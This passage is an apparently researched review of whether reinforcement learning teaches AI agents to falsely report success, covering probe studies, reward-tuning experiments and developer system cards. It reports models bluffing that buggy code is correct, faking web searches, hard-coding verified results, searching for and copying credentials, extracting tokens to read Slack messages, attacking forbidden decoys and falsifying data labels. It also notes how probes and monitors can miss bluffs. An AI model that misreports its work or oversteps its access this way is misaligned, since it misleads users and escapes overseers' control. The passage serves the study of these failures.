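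*MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) looked for evidence in models' internal activity, the numbers they compute as they process text. A simple classifier called a probe can learn to predict behaviour from these numbers. The study collected 3,210 runs by three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. In some runs the tools worked, and in others a file was missing or unreadable, or a download was impossible. In 940 runs, the agent's report implied that it had completed a task when it hadn't, for instance because it had used a substitute file without saying so.

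The probe gave a run with a false report a higher risk score than a run with an accurate one 91% to 93% of the time. The best language-model judges did so 83% to 84% of the time, even with access to a record of the agent's actions. Before the agent wrote its final message, the average risk score was already higher in the runs with false reports.

The probe may have picked up something other than whether the agents knew they had failed. All the false reports came from failed tasks, while the accurate reports included every successful run, so a probe that only detected broken tools would do better than chance without detecting anything about honesty. Comparing false reports only with honest admissions of failure would be a better test.

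Part of the signal was also present before the agent had done anything. When Xu and colleagues removed the activity from the first step, the probe's score for the largest model fell from 92% to 87%. The agent can't know at that point that it will fail, so this part of the signal must reflect the task or the prompt.

Even if a model's activity contains the fact that the tool failed, the model may not use that fact in its report. Commentators on o3 made a similar point about knowledge in general. A model may describe the right algorithm for a puzzle when asked in the abstract, but use trial and error when given the puzzle. To show that a model uses a signal, researchers would have to alter the signal and see whether the report changes. Xu and colleagues didn't do this, and they decline to infer any intention to deceive.

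They did show that agents could often correct themselves. When the risk score passed a threshold, their system had the agent check its report against what it had actually done. In tests where the prompt pressed agents to finish, this check reduced false reports from 57.9% to 18.4% for Gemma 3 12B and from 80.9% to 19.7% for Qwen3 8B. So the agents already had most of the evidence they needed, whether or not they had noticed it the first time.

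Probe results also differ across settings. Bottman and Oblomkov found that a probe could still read the truth from a model after its honesty had collapsed. But Huang and colleagues examined confident factual errors layer by layer and found no early signal that distinguished them from confident correct answers. A probe has something to detect in a model that has seen an error message, but perhaps not in one that holds a false belief.

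*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* notes that models won't confess to behaviour they don't know is wrong. This limits what honesty training can achieve, but lack of knowledge can't explain every false report. In the promise test, the late o3 checkpoint described its own plan as deception before carrying it out.

### Where the default comes from

Supporters of the incentive explanation can accept most of these findings, because fixing a behaviour with an instruction doesn't show what caused it. If outcome rewards had taught a model to give an answer unless its prompt offered an alternative, adding a failure status would help just as much as it did in Sethi and colleagues' tests. Similarly, GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining questions when Kalai and colleagues told it that only correct answers counted, but that doesn't show that its habit of declining was unrelated to its training.

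The three studies of tool failure also tested finished models and didn't vary their training. They show how much a prompt or a fault changes a given model's behaviour, but not how much outcome-based training had already changed it. Comparing the models doesn't show which training recipe makes agents more honest either, because their ranking depends so heavily on the test. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest rate of false success claims of Zhu and colleagues' six models, at 6.0%, but the highest rate of fabrication of Kaynar and colleagues' four.

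Feng and colleagues' results with a 32-billion-parameter model give some support to both sides. The model admitted no failures unprompted even before their reinforcement learning began, so the outcome rewards they used later can't have caused that default. But after the training, the effectiveness of asking for failure reports in the prompt varied greatly from run to run.

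## Does honesty fall when only the reward is changed?

Researchers can get closer to isolating the effect of the reward by testing the same model before and after outcome-based training. A stronger design trains copies of one model on the same tasks and changes only the reward. In most before-and-after comparisons, models say "I don't know" less often after training, with drops ranging from tiny to almost total. Experiments that vary the reward show that its size can determine whether a small model ends up honest or nearly always bluffs.

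### Refusals before and after training on mathematics

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and any other response earned 0. That included "I don't know", even though they had added an instruction to every question to reply that way if the model didn't know.

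After training, all four models refused fewer unanswerable questions on all three test sets. These questions included word problems with a key number missing. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Some refusal rates fell by more than 80%, but they were low to begin with, so the models already answered most of these questions before training.

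The exam argument predicts this result. Chance is a less likely explanation, since honesty would fall in all four models only one time in 16 if it were equally likely to rise or fall in each. The training set contained no unanswerable problems, so the models must have carried a habit over from solvable ones. The incentive argument can explain behaviour on infeasible tasks only if habits carry over in this way.

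Song and colleagues next replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, on which only a refusal earned 1.

| Model | Unanswerable word problems refused, ordinary training → with 10% unanswerable | Accuracy on school mathematics, ordinary → with 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 83% → 79% |
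| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 80% → 80% |

This raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate above its original 30%. The small mathematics model needed a 30% share of unanswerable problems to reach a refusal rate of about 90%, probably because it refused so rarely that there was seldom a refusal to reward during training. Accuracy fell by 3 to 10 points on problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, but by only 1 or 2 points on Olympiad problems. At a 50% share, Llama's average accuracy on solvable problems dropped from about 0.36 to 0.25.

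The habit of refusing also spread to unanswerable factual questions, 99% of which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused. But that test set contained only unanswerable questions, so the figure doesn't show whether the model had also begun refusing factual questions it could answer. The fix changed both the training problems and the reward. A model that practises only solvable problems may come to treat every problem as solvable, regardless of the reward for refusing.

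### Reasoning models and their starting points

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested two reasoning models and the models they were built from on more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. DeepSeek R1 Distill abstained on 46% of them, compared with 66% for Llama 3.3 70B. s1.1 abstained on 43%, compared with 71% for Qwen2.5 32B. The average fall was 24 percentage points.

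Neither comparison isolates the effect of the reward, though. R1 Distill learned by imitating the output of DeepSeek R1, and s1.1 also learned from example reasoning. Imitation may pass on a reluctance that outcome rewards created in the original model, or it may just teach the model to end with a solution because every example does. The test format could also have widened the gap, because the researchers inserted the words "Final Answer" after the reasoning, which prompts the model to answer.

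Tülu 3, a family of open models, allows a more direct comparison because its developers released the models from each training stage. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks lowered the abstention rate from 53% to 51% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 67% to 66% in the 70-billion-parameter one. Those drops are hard to distinguish from measurement error because the model judging the answers agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The previous stage, which trained the models on preferred responses, had raised abstention by ten points at both sizes.

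The comparison that best isolates outcome-based training at 70 billion parameters shows almost no effect on honesty. The Tülu models and those that Song and colleagues trained were trained on different data and tested on different questions, and the two studies don't show which difference mattered.

The reasoning models often wrote doubts into their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models can internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

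### A reward that pays for a bluff

Bottman and Oblomkov built a task in which a model can vouch for work that is wrong, which isn't quite the same as guessing the answer to an unanswerable question. The model reads a short Python function and a description of what the function should do, and must call the function correct or buggy. Half of the functions are correct. The others each contain one small change that makes them fail a hidden test.

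To call a function buggy, the model must also give a counterexample, an input on which the function fails. One function should return a chosen term of an arithmetic progression, but the researchers had changed $n-1$ to $n-2$ in its formula. For the fifth term of a progression that starts at 1 and rises by 2, the original returns 9 and the altered version returns 7. The checker runs both versions on this input and accepts it as a counterexample.

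Tests can prove that a program is wrong but not that it is right, so a reward based on tests will reward the verdict "correct" whenever the tests miss a bug. Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately imitated this weakness. They gave a reward of $b$ for "correct" on every program without running any test, so calling a buggy program "correct" always earned $b$. The verdict "buggy" earned $r$ only if the counterexample worked.

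In the code experiments, the reward for bluffing, $b$, was 0.3. Before reinforcement learning, 73.5% of the counterexamples from a 3-billion-parameter coding model worked. At that rate, an honest answer on a buggy program earns 0.285 on average if $r$ is 0.388, slightly less than the bluff, and 0.375 if $r$ is 0.51. If $p$ is the share of counterexamples that work, the honest answer earns more than the bluff when $pr/b$ is above 1. This is the earlier break-even rule, except that here the dishonest option has the guaranteed reward.

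### What decides whether honesty rises

Comparing the two payments on buggy programs leaves out the correct programs, which also affect the model. Bottman and Oblomkov worked out what one small GRPO update does when a batch contains both kinds. On average, it makes the model more honest about buggy programs when

$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa$$

The term $\tilde{p}$ is the success rate of the model's counterexamples, weighted towards programs on which its verdict still varies. If the model calls a program buggy with probability $h$, the program's weight is $h(1-h)$. The weight is largest, at 1/4, when $h = 1/2$, and zero when the model always gives the same verdict, since GRPO then has no difference in verdicts to learn from. For the coding model, $\tilde{p}$ was 0.67, compared with an unweighted rate of 0.735.

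The term $\kappa$ is the pull of the correct programs. There, "correct" is the right verdict and earns $b$, while "buggy" earns nothing, so training pushes the model towards "correct". The model uses the same parameters for every program, and some of that push carries over to the buggy ones. Its size is

$$\kappa = s\,\frac{W_o\,c}{W_t\,b}$$

$W_o$ is the sum of the weights $h(1-h)$ over the correct programs, and $W_t$ is the same sum over the buggy ones. Their ratio compares how undecided the model is about the two kinds of program. The payoff gap $c$ is how much more the right verdict earns than the wrong one on a correct program. In the code task it equals $b$, so the two cancel. The coupling $s$ measures how far an update on correct programs moves the verdict on buggy ones, relative to an update on the buggy programs themselves. It would be 0 if the model separated correct from buggy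 programs completely and 1 if it treated every program alike.

Bottman and Oblomkov measured $s$ from the model's gradients and got 0.89 for the coding model, which makes $\kappa$ about 0.92. Honesty would then rise from the first step only if $r$ exceeded roughly 0.86, more than twice the 0.41 at which an honest answer alone breaks even.

The derivation assumes small updates and replaces the individual effects that programs have on one another with an average. It gives only the direction of the next update, so finding where a run ends requires tracking $\tilde{p}$ and $\kappa$ as training changes them.

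### Runs on both sides of the break-even point

Before reinforcement learning, the coding model labeled 66% of buggy programs buggy and 80% of correct programs correct. The table shows the results of varying $r$.

| $pr/b$ | Buggy programs called buggy at step 10 | At the end | Correct programs called correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 19% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.80 | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.95 | 22% | 0% | 100% |
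| 1.25 | 26% | 39% | 97% |
| 2.00 | 51% | 74% | 79% |
| 3.00 | 87% | 93% | 45% |

The runs at 0.50 and 0.80 lasted 30 steps, and the others lasted 100. Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model of similar size, behaved much the same way. Each code run was done only once, and the runs show only that the threshold lies between 0.95 and 2.

Most of the other evidence comes from Datalog, a simple logic language in which the researchers could generate as many puzzles as they needed. The model receives some facts and rules and decides whether a goal follows from them. To show that it doesn't, the model must list everything that does follow, and a checker can verify the list. The model gets a reward of $b$ for claiming that the goal follows, even without a valid proof, so this claim is the equivalent of "correct".

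In these puzzles, changing only the reward changed how honest the models were. With $b$ fixed at 0.6, two runs of a 3-billion-parameter model with $r$ at 0.62 ended with no honest verdicts on puzzles where the goal didn't follow. Two runs of the same model with $r$ at 0.83 gave honest verdicts 94% and 96% of the time. When only valid proofs and lists received a reward, so that a bluff got nothing, the models stayed at least 90% honest throughout.

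Across seven combinations of model and task, no run that started with $pr/b$ above 1 ended in collapse, which Bottman and Oblomkov define as at most 20% honest verdicts. Some runs that started slightly below 1 also stayed honest. They trained without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. They calculate that including that division would lower the threshold for one of the Datalog models to $r = b$, where $pr/b$ is 0.77, but they didn't train a model that way.

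### Checked pay against random pay

A run can recover from below the break-even point because the model gets better at the honest option. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov trained matching runs with a lottery in place of the checker. The lottery gave an honest verdict a reward of $r$ with a probability equal to the starting model's success rate. An honest verdict therefore had the same expected reward in both sets of runs at the start of training, but under the lottery, writing better lists did not increase the model's reward.

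Four pairs of Datalog runs started at a ratio of 0.95. Under the checker, honesty fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85% by step 160. Under the lottery, it fell to 1% or less in all four. The checked models' success rate had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised the ratio from 0.95 to about 1.06. Most of that rise came from real improvement, not from the models no longer trying the puzzles they found hard.

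In the nine pairs that started below the break-even point, five checked runs stayed honest or recovered, two ended in between, and two collapsed. All nine lottery runs collapsed. Random reward does not by itself make agents dishonest, since the two lottery runs above the break-even point ended 87% and 100% honest.

Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race between bluffs crowding out honest tries and honest tries getting better. If honest verdicts become too rare, the checker has too few to reward, and the collapse looks permanent. At a ratio of 0.80, bluffs crowded out honest tries in every run. At 0.93, honest tries improved fast enough to avoid this in one of two checked runs, although the two runs had looked alike for the first 30 steps.

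They also built a simulation of the race and recorded its predictions for harder puzzles before starting those runs. The simulation gave each checked run a 4% to 13% chance of ending honest and predicted that every lottery run would collapse. None of the three checked runs ended honest, and all three lottery runs collapsed.

### The early dip and the cost of paying too much

Just above the break-even point, honesty first falls and then partly recovers. At a ratio of 1.25, the share of buggy programs that the coding model called buggy fell from 66% to zero by step 30, then rose to 39% by step 100.

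The correct programs cause the dip. Early in training the model is still uncertain about them, so $\kappa$ is large and makes the model more likely to call any program correct. Once the model reliably calls correct programs correct, those programs stop having this effect and $\kappa$ shrinks. To check this, the researchers trained the coding model at the same ratio on buggy programs only. After ten steps it called 92% of them buggy, compared with 26% in the ordinary run. But without correct programs in training, nothing kept it from mislabelling them, and by step 30 it called every program buggy.

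The same spillover limits how much honesty developers can gain by changing the reward. At three times the break-even point, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy, although no counterexample to a correct program can earn a reward. At twice the break-even point, they judged correct programs about as well as before training. The researchers had predicted that the limit would be about 2.2 times the break-even point.

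This also shows a weakness in the measure of honesty. A model that calls every program buggy would count as 100% honest on the buggy ones, even though calling a correct program buggy is also a false claim. For the coding model, honesty is calculated to rise from the first step without this side effect only when $r$ is between about 0.86 and 0.88.

### Generous first, then strict

The race suggests that developers could first reward checked honest answers generously, wait for the success rate to rise, and then cut the reward. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a Datalog model at a ratio of 3 for 100 steps, then cut the reward to the level that had given a ratio of 0.95 for the untrained model. The model stayed between 89% and 99% honest for another 100 steps, without the dip seen in runs that began at the lower reward.

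The schedule made a larger difference on the harder puzzles. The generous phase there rewarded only valid proofs and lists, and raised the success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. Training then used a reward that put the original model at a ratio of 0.92 and the improved model at 1.07. Three runs of the improved model ended 78% to 82% honest, compared with 20% to 47% for three runs of the original.

The scheduled models had trained for longer, which could account for some of the advantage. In a control run where the generous phase used the lottery, the success rate didn't improve, and honesty dipped to 29% after the cut before recovering to 83%. The checker therefore seems to have prevented such a dip, but this was a single run, and the researchers tried the schedule from only one generously trained model at each difficulty.

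### When the certain payment goes to "I don't know"

In a further experiment with the roles reversed, Bottman and Oblomkov had a 1.5-billion-parameter model answer school mathematics problems. It earned 1 for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and lost $L$ for a wrong answer. Adding $L$ to every reward doesn't change which option is better. "I don't know" then earns $L$ for certain, while trying earns $1 + L$ if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

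| Task | Pays for certain | Pays only if it checks out | What collapse looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | "Correct" | "Buggy", with a counterexample | The model vouches for buggy programs |
| Mathematics | "I don't know" | An answer | The model never tries |

The model answered 70.1% of the training problems correctly, which puts the break-even penalty at 2.34. With penalties of 0.59 and 1.87, it abstained on 3% of problems or fewer. With a penalty of 9.4, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved eight times out of eight before training. Saying "I don't know" about those problems is also a false report, although it understates the model's ability.

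With a penalty of 2.9, slightly above the break-even point, the model still answered 94% of problems. Its accuracy had risen past the 75% needed to make answering worthwhile, much as the checked Datalog runs had recovered.

An ideal test-taker would abstain only on problems where its chance of success was too low. The trained models mostly adopted one habit for all problems, either answering or abstaining. Under the mild penalties, they still answered most of the problems they were likely to get wrong, and under the harsh one, they abstained even on problems they always got right. A break-even rule can therefore predict whether a model will tend to answer or abstain, but the model may still abstain on the wrong problems.

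### What remains inside a collapsed model

A model that bluffs may have lost the ability to tell true from false, or it may still have that ability but no longer report what is true. To find out which, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe to the Datalog model's internal activity before reinforcement learning, to predict whether a goal followed from the facts. They then applied the probe, unchanged, to ten models whose honesty had collapsed.

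When given one puzzle where the goal followed and one where it didn't, the probe still ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time. But its scores had shifted, so with its original cutoff it labelled 55% to 98% of the puzzles where the goal didn't follow as ones where it did, matching the models' false answers. Anyone who used such a probe as a lie detector without readjusting it would have missed most of the bluffs.

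The collapsed models therefore still contained the information needed for an honest answer. Like the earlier probe results, this doesn't show that they used it or intended to mislead. The researchers tried the probe only on Datalog, so the code models may have behaved differently.

### Why honesty collapses in some runs and drifts in others

Bottman and Oblomkov could often predict from the rewards whether models would remain honest. In Feng and colleagues' repeated runs, the rate at which models admitted failure varied widely around its starting value. The two results are compatible if honesty depends on whether another behavior earns more reward.

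Bottman and Oblomkov prove that GRPO's average push towards one of two verdicts is proportional to the difference between their expected rewards. On a buggy program, the bluff earns $b$ and an honest verdict earns $pr$ on average, so GRPO pushes towards whichever is larger, unless they are equal. In Feng and colleagues' puzzles, an admission and a false success claim both earn 0 after a failed attempt, so the reward favours neither. This suggests that honesty falls predictably when a competing action earns more, and drifts in no consistent direction when admitting a failure earns the same as hiding it. This is an inference, since neither group tested both kinds of reward on the same task.

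Several results fit the view that honesty falls reliably when guessing earns more reward than admitting failure, and varies by chance when the two earn about the same. Song and colleagues' models had to choose between "I don't know" and a guess that might earn a reward of 1, and refusals fell in all four models. In Feng and colleagues' 20 runs, the average admission rate at step 210 was almost the same as before training, and it fell only after that, while the standard deviation between runs tripled between steps 15 and 300. A steady push from the reward would have moved the average much earlier. In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, the outcome depended on chance mainly near the break-even point, where the two options earn almost the same reward.

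It is harder to explain why admissions fell when Feng and colleagues trained three of their small models for longer, and why the average was low in their 7-billion-parameter runs. Perhaps admitting failure could still reduce a model's reward in those puzzles. A model that writes a failure report also stops searching, so it loses the chance to earn a reward of 1 on a puzzle it could still have solved. The Tülu models present a different problem, because abstaining did compete with answering there and yet hardly fell.

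One could test the account by repeating Feng and colleagues' 20 runs with a grader that gives a small reward for false success claims, and then increasing that reward. The average admission rate should fall as the reward grows, and the rates of individual runs should end up closer together.

Even if that worked, it might not carry over to the agents people use. Bottman and Oblomkov trained models with at most 3.8 billion parameters for at most 200 steps, on tasks that take a single response, and they say larger models and open-ended tasks are untested. A coding agent that works for hours can run more tests, change its approach and choose when to report. Its false claims earn reward only when a grader accepts them, so neither $b$ nor $p$ would be a fixed number developers could measure in advance.

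## What the laboratories' reports on their own models show

Most public evidence about the training of the large models people use comes from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. System cards cover long tasks and real conversations, which the small experiments lack. But developers rarely change only one thing between models, and they choose most of the tests themselves.

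In its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI writes that models may learn some deception from human text, but that reinforcement learning can also teach them to be overconfident, cheat or "trick" fallible graders, because successful attempts earn a high reward. OpenAI offers no experiment to support this, but it did change what its training rewards.

### Rewarding GPT-5 for admitting failure

OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, and rewarded it for honestly admitting that it couldn't complete them. The tasks covered three settings in which OpenAI's earlier reasoning models had been especially deceptive. Some were coding tasks that had an obstacle the agent couldn't remove, such as missing network access, or far too much work to finish. Others required a tool, such as a web browser, that OpenAI had disabled or set to return error codes. In the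 rest, OpenAI removed something essential from the user's request, such as the image the user was asking about.

A model normally learns nothing from infeasible tasks because every attempt fails, but OpenAI rewarded attempts that admitted failure. Even a small reward would be enough, because an agent gives up nothing by stopping when the task is impossible. OpenAI doesn't disclose how large the reward was.

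It then compared GPT-5 with o3, the model that had told Transluce's testers about its laptop.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses on coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive responses when browsing tools are broken | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive responses about missing images | 87% | 9% |
| Abstention on AbstentionBench questions that call for it | 44% | 53% |

The gains were largest on the tests that most resembled the training. Deceptive responses fell by 64% on the coding tasks, 82% with broken tools and 90% with missing images. On AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues' set of unanswerable questions, GPT-5 wrongly gave an answer only 16% less often than o3. A general increase in honesty would probably have produced a larger gain there, so it seems more likely that the new reward taught GPT-5 to admit particular kinds of failure.

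GPT-5's results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, support the same conclusion. Without web access it got 55% right and 40% wrong, so it declined only about 5%. GPT-5 had learned to say its browser was broken, but it still rarely said that it didn't know a fact. o3 got 54% right and 46% wrong, so it declined almost none. The smaller GPT-5 reasoning model declined about half of the questions, so not every model in the family shows this split between admitting failed tasks and admitting missing knowledge.

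We can't tell from the comparison how much of the improvement came from the new reward, because OpenAI also trained GPT-5 to make fewer factual errors, follow instructions better and flatter users less. On prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, its factual claims contained errors 65% less often than o3's. A more careful model might well report a broken tool more often even without the new reward. OpenAI reports a reduction for 10 of 11 types of coding obstacle, but we don't know which types appeared in training, so we can't tell whether the improvement carried over to new ones.

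The tests also can't detect a model that gives up too easily, because they count only cases where the model should have admitted a problem. A model that declared every task impossible would get a perfect score. Song and colleagues' small models lost some accuracy on solvable problems when they learned to refuse unsolvable ones, and these tests can't show whether the same happened to GPT-5.

### Deception in ordinary conversations

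OpenAI also used a monitor, a model that reads another model's reasoning, to look for deception in a large set of conversations representative of real use. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. On an internal set of labelled conversations, 81% of its flags were correct and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. The 81% may not hold in real use, because false alarms make up a larger share of the flags when deception is rare.

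The rate of deception in ordinary traffic depends on both how often the model fails and how often it misreports its failures. Suppose one model fails at 10% of requests and misreports half of its failures, while a more capable model fails at 5% and also misreports half. The more capable model deceives its users half as often, but it is no more likely to admit a failure. GPT-5 was more capable than o3, so this could explain some of the fall from 4.8% to 2.1%. The impossible tasks avoid this problem because neither model can succeed at them, but they are less realistic.

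### A false search that a training bug rewarded

GPT-5.1 Thinking, the next model in the series, developed a habit of opening its web browser to do arithmetic and then behaving as if it had searched the web. OpenAI staff called this "calculator hacking". In a passage quoted by the forum commenter Jayjader, OpenAI traces the habit to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool. The habit accounted for most of the deceptive behaviour that OpenAI found in GPT-5.1 after release.

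This is stronger evidence about training than the comparison between GPT-5 and o3, because OpenAI identified a specific reward that matches the deception. OpenAI's explanation also resembles Interconnects' guess that o3's training rewarded fake tool use when it passed for real use. However, the passage doesn't describe a second training run with the bug removed, so the causal claim rests on OpenAI's diagnosis. The model was also faking a search that it may not have needed, rather than hiding a failure.

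OpenAI's later *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists the habit, under the name "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", among the deceptive behaviours that the company checks for before release. By GPT-5.6, OpenAI no longer saw it in simulated ChatGPT conversations.

### Why the rates don't form a series

GPT-5's four rates cannot be followed through its successors because OpenAI kept changing what it measured. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI took recent conversations with an earlier model, had GPT-5.4 write a new final response to each, and labelled the results automatically. OpenAI calls a later version of this method deployment simulation. The method shows how often a behaviour would occur in ordinary use, whereas GPT-5's tests put the model in situations designed to provoke deception.

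The figures that come closest to measuring false reports of success use three different methods.

| Model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | False claims to have finished an impossible coding task | 29%, against 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Misrepresented completion in simulated ChatGPT conversations | About 30% lower than GPT-5.5 |
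| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Misleading final reports on coding tasks chosen to provoke them | One quarter of GPT-5.6 Sol's rate |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Failure to mention that the search tool was unavailable | One tenth of GPT-5.6 Sol's rate |

GPT-5 falsely reported its work on 17% of blocked coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 did so on 29% of impossible ones. The tasks were different, so the higher rate doesn't show that the problem returned. Multiplying the ratios together also wouldn't give a valid estimate of how much Astra has improved on GPT-5.

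OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, which worked with OpenAI on reward-seeking, gave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 the same task, so their results can be compared. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success about four times as often as GPT-5.4, so developers can't assume that honesty about failure will carry over from one model to the next. But the result comes from one task, and GPT-5.5 showed no deceptive actions on Apollo's other tests of covert behaviour.

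OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as a model that keeps going until the work is done, and attributes its higher success rate in simulated cyberattacks to this persistence. If the incentive argument is right, persistence and reluctance to admit failure should rise together. Both rose in GPT-5.5, but this is only one model, and its training differed from its predecessor's in ways that OpenAI doesn't fully describe. In ordinary ChatGPT conversations, some kinds of deception became more common and others less common.

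### Better in conversation, worse in coding

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol varied with the test setting. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that in simulated ChatGPT conversations, the model misrepresented completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 and concealed uncertainty 10% less often. In simulated coding work inside OpenAI, it more often took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to.

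The estimated improvement in conversation isn't very reliable. OpenAI tested many categories without correcting for the chance that some would change at random. The rates in its simulation of GPT-5.5 typically differed from those in the model's real conversations by a factor of 1.5, which is larger than the 30% improvement. Comparing two simulations should cancel some of that error, but only if the error affects both models in the same way.

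A lower rate in conversation also doesn't mean that the model is candid when it fails. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* found that the GPT-5.6 models claimed to have finished nearly half of the reviews they had left incomplete.

OpenAI also gives examples from internal use. In one, a computing job couldn't read its cloud files. GPT-5.6 Sol searched hidden folders for saved access credentials, copied them to another machine and restarted the job. The user had asked the model to keep the job running, but hadn't authorised it to find or move credentials. This is similar to the password example, where the agent borrows a password from someone else's files.

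In another example, the model updated a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation. When someone challenged the claim, the model found that the script hard-coded the expected answer instead of calculating it. According to OpenAI's monitor, the model knew when it made the claim that it hadn't done the calculation. If the monitor is right, a better failure signal from the script wouldn't have prevented the false report.

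OpenAI suspects that the increase in overreach came partly from greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings, which its staff use widely. Instructions that stress persistence could strengthen the behaviour. This gives some support to both the prompt-based and the incentive-based explanations. A model may have learned in training to keep trying, and then receive a prompt to try even harder.

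### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra misrepresented its work a quarter as often as GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks that OpenAI selected to provoke dishonesty. These misrepresentations included false claims to have completed an action, checked a result or had access to a tool. In a simpler test, the task required a web search but the search tool was unavailable. Astra failed to acknowledge this a tenth as often as Sol.

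OpenAI later ran updated versions of the tests on two other GPT-6 models. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of misrepresentation was nearly eight times that of GPT-6 Sol, and GPT-5.6 Luna's was more than three times that of GPT-6 Luna. Because all three GPT-6 models improved, the cause is probably something in their shared training, not just Astra's greater ability.

The models also differed in how they responded to obstacles. When an agent in a simulated workplace had just received an access error or a similar restriction, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of attempts, compared with 19% for Astra. OpenAI wrote this test after Astra had finished training, so Astra couldn't have been trained on it. The result is therefore better evidence of a general change than GPT-5's results in settings that resembled its training. However, the test measures only what a model does when it meets an obstacle.

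A harder test used some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI planted another copy of the text in nearby infrastructure that the agent had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on this decoy in 55.4% of cases. Astra never attacked it, and solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of cases.

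OpenAI says it built no training tasks around such decoys, although its training penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions elsewhere. The result is therefore consistent with the effect of those penalties carrying over to a new situation. It doesn't show that Astra reports failure more honestly, since an agent can respect a boundary and still misdescribe what it achieved.

Even this single test has produced several figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives Sol's rate as 48.2%. In the updated version of the test, Sol attempted to exploit the decoy in 59.6% of cases and succeeded in 53.0%. These differences are small compared with the gap between Sol and Astra, whose rate was zero, but they would matter when comparing two models with similar rates.

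The deployment simulation produced less dramatic results. OpenAI had both models continue 54,218 past coding tasks from inside the company. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of Sol's. Milder problems, including overstating confidence or success, fell from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, but searching for credentials became more common. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

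These results don't show which change in training improved Astra's reports. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists improvements ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to grading during reinforcement learning. Astra was also trained to apply OpenAI's written principles to many situations. The better reports could have come from penalties for cheating, training on the principles, different pretraining, or a combination.

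### Outside tests and the shelved model

OpenAI publishes some outside tests alongside its own, and the results don't always agree. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 attempts, about 12%, Astra acted maliciously outside the challenge, for example by contributing harmful code to someone else's software project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in only 2 of 500 attempts.

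So a model that never attacked OpenAI's decoy did attack outside targets in a different test. The difference between 12% and 0.4% also shows that a clear instruction can greatly change a model's behavior without any change in its training, as it did in Zhu and colleagues' tests of broken tools. But in the attempts that AISI examined most closely on this point, Astra's reasoning always covered what was in scope, and the model often crossed the boundary anyway, so not knowing the rules can't fully explain its behavior.

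Apollo tested whether Astra would falsify results in a simulated research task. It entered false data labels in 17 of 10,000 attempts, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some cases Astra repeated the false claims when questioned afterwards, or withheld a correction.

The published cards are also a selected sample. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

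Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra for those reasons suggests that the tests affect real decisions. But it also makes the trend across released models look better than the trend across all the models OpenAI trained. Astra's results would be at least as useful for studying how training affects honesty as those of the two models around it, and could be the most informative of the three if its training differed only slightly from theirs.

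### Anthropic's Claude models

Anthropic's tests of impossible tasks have focused on workarounds. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the company's alignment assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports how often models "hacked" their way past coding problems with no legitimate solution. Anthropic ran the test with and without a prompt telling the model not to hack.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
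|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems, no added prompt | 45.0% | 37.5% |
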